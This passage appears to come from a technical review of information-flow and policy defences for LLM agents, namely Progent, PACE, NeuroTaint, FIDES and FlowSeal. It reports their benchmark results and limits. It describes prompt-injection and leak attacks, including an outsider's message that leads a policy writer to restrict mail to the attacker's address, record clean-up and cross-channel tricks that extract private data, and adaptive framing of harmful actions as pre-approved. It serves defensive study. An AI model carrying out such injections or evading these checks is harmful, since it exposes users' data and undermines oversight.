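The solver doesn't check whether a narrower policy still allows the right actions. Nobody knows Bob's address when the errand starts, so the first policy may allow mail to anyone. The outsider's message saying that Bob has moved may then lead the policy-writing model to propose a rule that allows mail only to the outsider's address. Because this rule is narrower than the first policy, the harness applies it without asking for approval.

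With GPT-4o, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On the ASB benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues say Progent preserved the agent's utility. These tests approved every request for wider permissions to simulate a careless user, so the low rates come from the policies the model wrote and not from the guarantee. With the first policy frozen, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to 0%, and only 6% of updates were expansions.

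### PACE

PACE builds a graph of the values an agent has received and the calls it has made. Before each call, it checks whether the graph contains a path from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect. It also compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorised, including the resource, arguments and budget. Text the model generates cannot add to that authority.

Li and colleagues prove their guarantees for PACE-C, a version that blocks any call that would restore a path the first check cut. All their experiments use PACE-P, which can allow such a call if the user's request authorised it. They show why with an ablation, in which they switched off parts of the system and tested it with a local Qwen model on a subset of each benchmark. AgentDyn is a benchmark with more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo.

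| Checks in use | AgentDojo attacks succeed | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn attacks succeed | AgentDyn utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Paths only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| User's authority only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full PACE-P | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

Tracking paths stopped every attack here, but it also blocked most of the work, much as labels do in an ordinary agent. Checking the user's authority was almost as secure and far less restrictive. This suggests it is better to check whether the user requested an action than whether untrusted text was involved, at least on tasks where the request is detailed enough to tell.

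The paper's main claim is that PACE-P lowers utility by at most three percentage points on the full benchmarks, but utility halved on the AgentDyn subset. In the worst group on AgentDojo, attacks still succeeded 5.1% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 8.1% with a GPT-5.6 model, down from nearly 100% without a defence.

The comparisons with rival defences need caution. Li and colleagues report that attacks succeeded against CaMeL 28% and 36% of the time with the same two models, but none succeeded when SecureClaw's developers ran CaMeL's published code. One possible reason is that PACE allows the attacker to write tool descriptions, which CaMeL trusts. On WASP, a web-browsing benchmark, FIDES with Qwen completed no tasks and let through 40% of attacks, compared with 19% for an undefended agent. Labels seem unlikely to have doubled the attack success rate, so the way FIDES was adapted to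 WASP may be at fault.

### Estimating influence after the run

FIDES treats everything in the context as having influenced the output, whereas NeuroTaint tries to identify which parts did. NeuroTaint compares each sensitive call in the log of a finished run with the untrusted text that came before it. It checks for a marker planted in the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning, both in the whole source and in smaller chunks.

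Text can influence an agent's tool call even when none of its phrases appear in the call. For example, a poisoned search result might make an agent send its findings to a different service. To detect this kind of influence, NeuroTaint replaces the suspect text with neutral text and uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a benchmark they built for the purpose. Half of its 400 scenarios contain a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of those flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct, so it missed about 13 flows and raised about 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of those two percentages, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The audit added an average of a quarter of a second per run.

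That comparison is unfair to FIDES, which is designed to prevent possible flows, not to identify actual ones. FIDES labels the tool call as well as its arguments, so if the planning model had read the poisoned search result, the policy would block a sensitive call. Cai and colleagues also say that FIDES misses influence on the choice of tool, but their baseline seems to implement only part of the design.

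An estimate with a 6.5% miss rate is useful for investigating an incident. But if a harness used it to clear labels before an action, an attacker could look for wording that the estimator misses. The model that judges influence also reads the hostile text, which could manipulate it.

### Leaks without an injection

Labels can also protect against people who ask the agent for private information. Shim and colleagues describe an assistant that stores a man's mental health diagnosis, which his former wife wants to learn. An earlier defence used the prompt to tell the model to check identity and get consent whenever someone requested information.

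Three new attacks did not look like requests. In the first, the attacker shares a document and invites the assistant to fill in its section. In the second, the attacker mixes true and false records, asks the assistant to clean up the list, and learns which records are true from the entries it refuses to delete. In the third, the attacker makes the request on one channel and collects the answer on another. These attacks extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the sensitive items, while the attacks that the prompt was designed to resist extracted 1.9% to 3.0%.

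FlowSeal labels records by owner and checks every write or share in code, whether or not the model recognises a privacy question. Leakage fell to between 0% and 3.3%. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, against 75.9% under the best rival defence. In a live test with Gmail and Notion, leakage from the clean-up attack was 0%, compared with 34.7% under a defence that relies on the model's reasoning. But FlowSeal is not designed to stop prompt injection, so the office assistant would also need a separate defence against it.

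### Do these defences survive adaptive attackers?

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attackers broke published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks in fixed tests. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the evidence for defences outside the model comes mostly from the same kind of fixed test.

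An adaptive attack on Progent presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already approved, to get the policy writer to permit it. The tests used part of AgentDojo, with Qwen2.5 7B as both the agent and the policy writer. The figures are averages over three runs.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
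| Utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The attack used a single handwritten template rather than an automated search, so the result is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks. The drawbacks are clearer. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and a small model lost two fifths of its utility, unlike GPT-4o in the original tests. The team works for a company that builds security tools of this kind, and the results are not peer-reviewed.

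Li and colleagues searched for attacks on PACE-P, with up to 50 attempts on each of 30 AgentDojo cases. The search broke the undefended agent in 21 cases and PACE-P in none, though the 95% confidence interval for PACE-P's true failure rate extends to 11.4%. Every target was an action the user had not authorised. Neither team tested an attacker who uses only permitted actions, such as one who gets the assistant to send Bob the wrong contract.

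### Who assigns the labels and writes the policies?

Every guarantee in this area depends on correct labels or policies. FIDES needs someone to label each tool's output. PACE needs a description of every tool's effects, and its developers wrote separate policies for each benchmark. NeuroTaint comes with a list of risky sources and actions that users can extend. In Progent, a model writes most of the rules, which saves work but can produce mistakes.

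*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on its policies being correct and complete, and that a hostile tool result could loosen those policies during an update. The first objection still applies, but the second seems to concern an earlier version of Progent, since the current one requires approval for any loosening.

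Some labels can come from existing records. Costa and colleagues suggest taking an email's permitted readers from its list of recipients, and mail servers can verify a sender's address. But the sender may have shared the email with people not on the list, and a verified address proves only that an outsider wrote from his own account. Narisetty and colleagues find that every system they examined under-specifies how labels are assigned. They add that the deployed version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so forgetting a label removes protection without causing a visible failure.

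### When may a label be relaxed?

An agent that never relaxed a label would soon be unable to act. Relaxing a confidentiality label is called declassification, and relaxing an integrity label is called endorsement.

The user can do either by approving an action. Approval works well for Bob's new address if the user knows how to reach him by phone, but Narisetty and colleagues note that an attacker can try to deceive the user and that frequent approval requests cause fatigue. They consider the deepest open problem to be tasks in which untrusted text must drive an action, such as adding a meeting requested in an email to the calendar.

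FIDES's restricted answers relax a label without human approval, and the answer's type limits how much the underlying data can influence the agent. Costa and colleagues also mention upgrading a document to trusted if a classifier finds no injection in it. They warn that this can weaken the guarantee, and an attacker's text that gets past the classifier would have the same authority as trusted text.

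FlowSeal uses a language model to decide whether an outgoing text reveals a protected record. The model sees only the record and the text, not the conversation with the requester, so the requester can't argue with it. The model can still misjudge a paraphrase, but the harness always runs the check when one is needed.

If a company requires every important tool call to be trusted but doesn't restrict who may receive which data, private data can leave only through calls that no untrusted text influenced. Costa and colleagues say one can then assume that the user intended the release. That assumption accounts for attacks, but not for a model that attaches the wrong file by mistake.

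### Labels in memory

A label protects later sessions only if the memory store saves it. In FIDES's formal model, anything a tool writes gets the join of the call's label and the labels of everything the tool read. The assistant's note that Bob has moved would therefore stay untrusted, and a month later the harness would either refuse to send an invoice to the address in it or ask the user first. Cai and colleagues point out that labels held only at runtime are lost when the session ends. NeuroTaint writes the labels into the stored entry and restores them when the agent retrieves it.

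Saved labels can carry over-restriction from one session to the next. Suppose the assistant summarises each day's work in a notes file that the harness loads in full. After one day with outside mail, the file is untrusted, and so is every later session from its first step. Labelling each entry separately limits the damage. Hiding untrusted entries in variables also helps, but the planning model then can't read them. Ouyang and Hou's signed memory relaxes labels according to estimated influence, which risks losing the untrusted label after several rewrites. PACE treats everything from memory as untrusted, including a reminder the user dictated.
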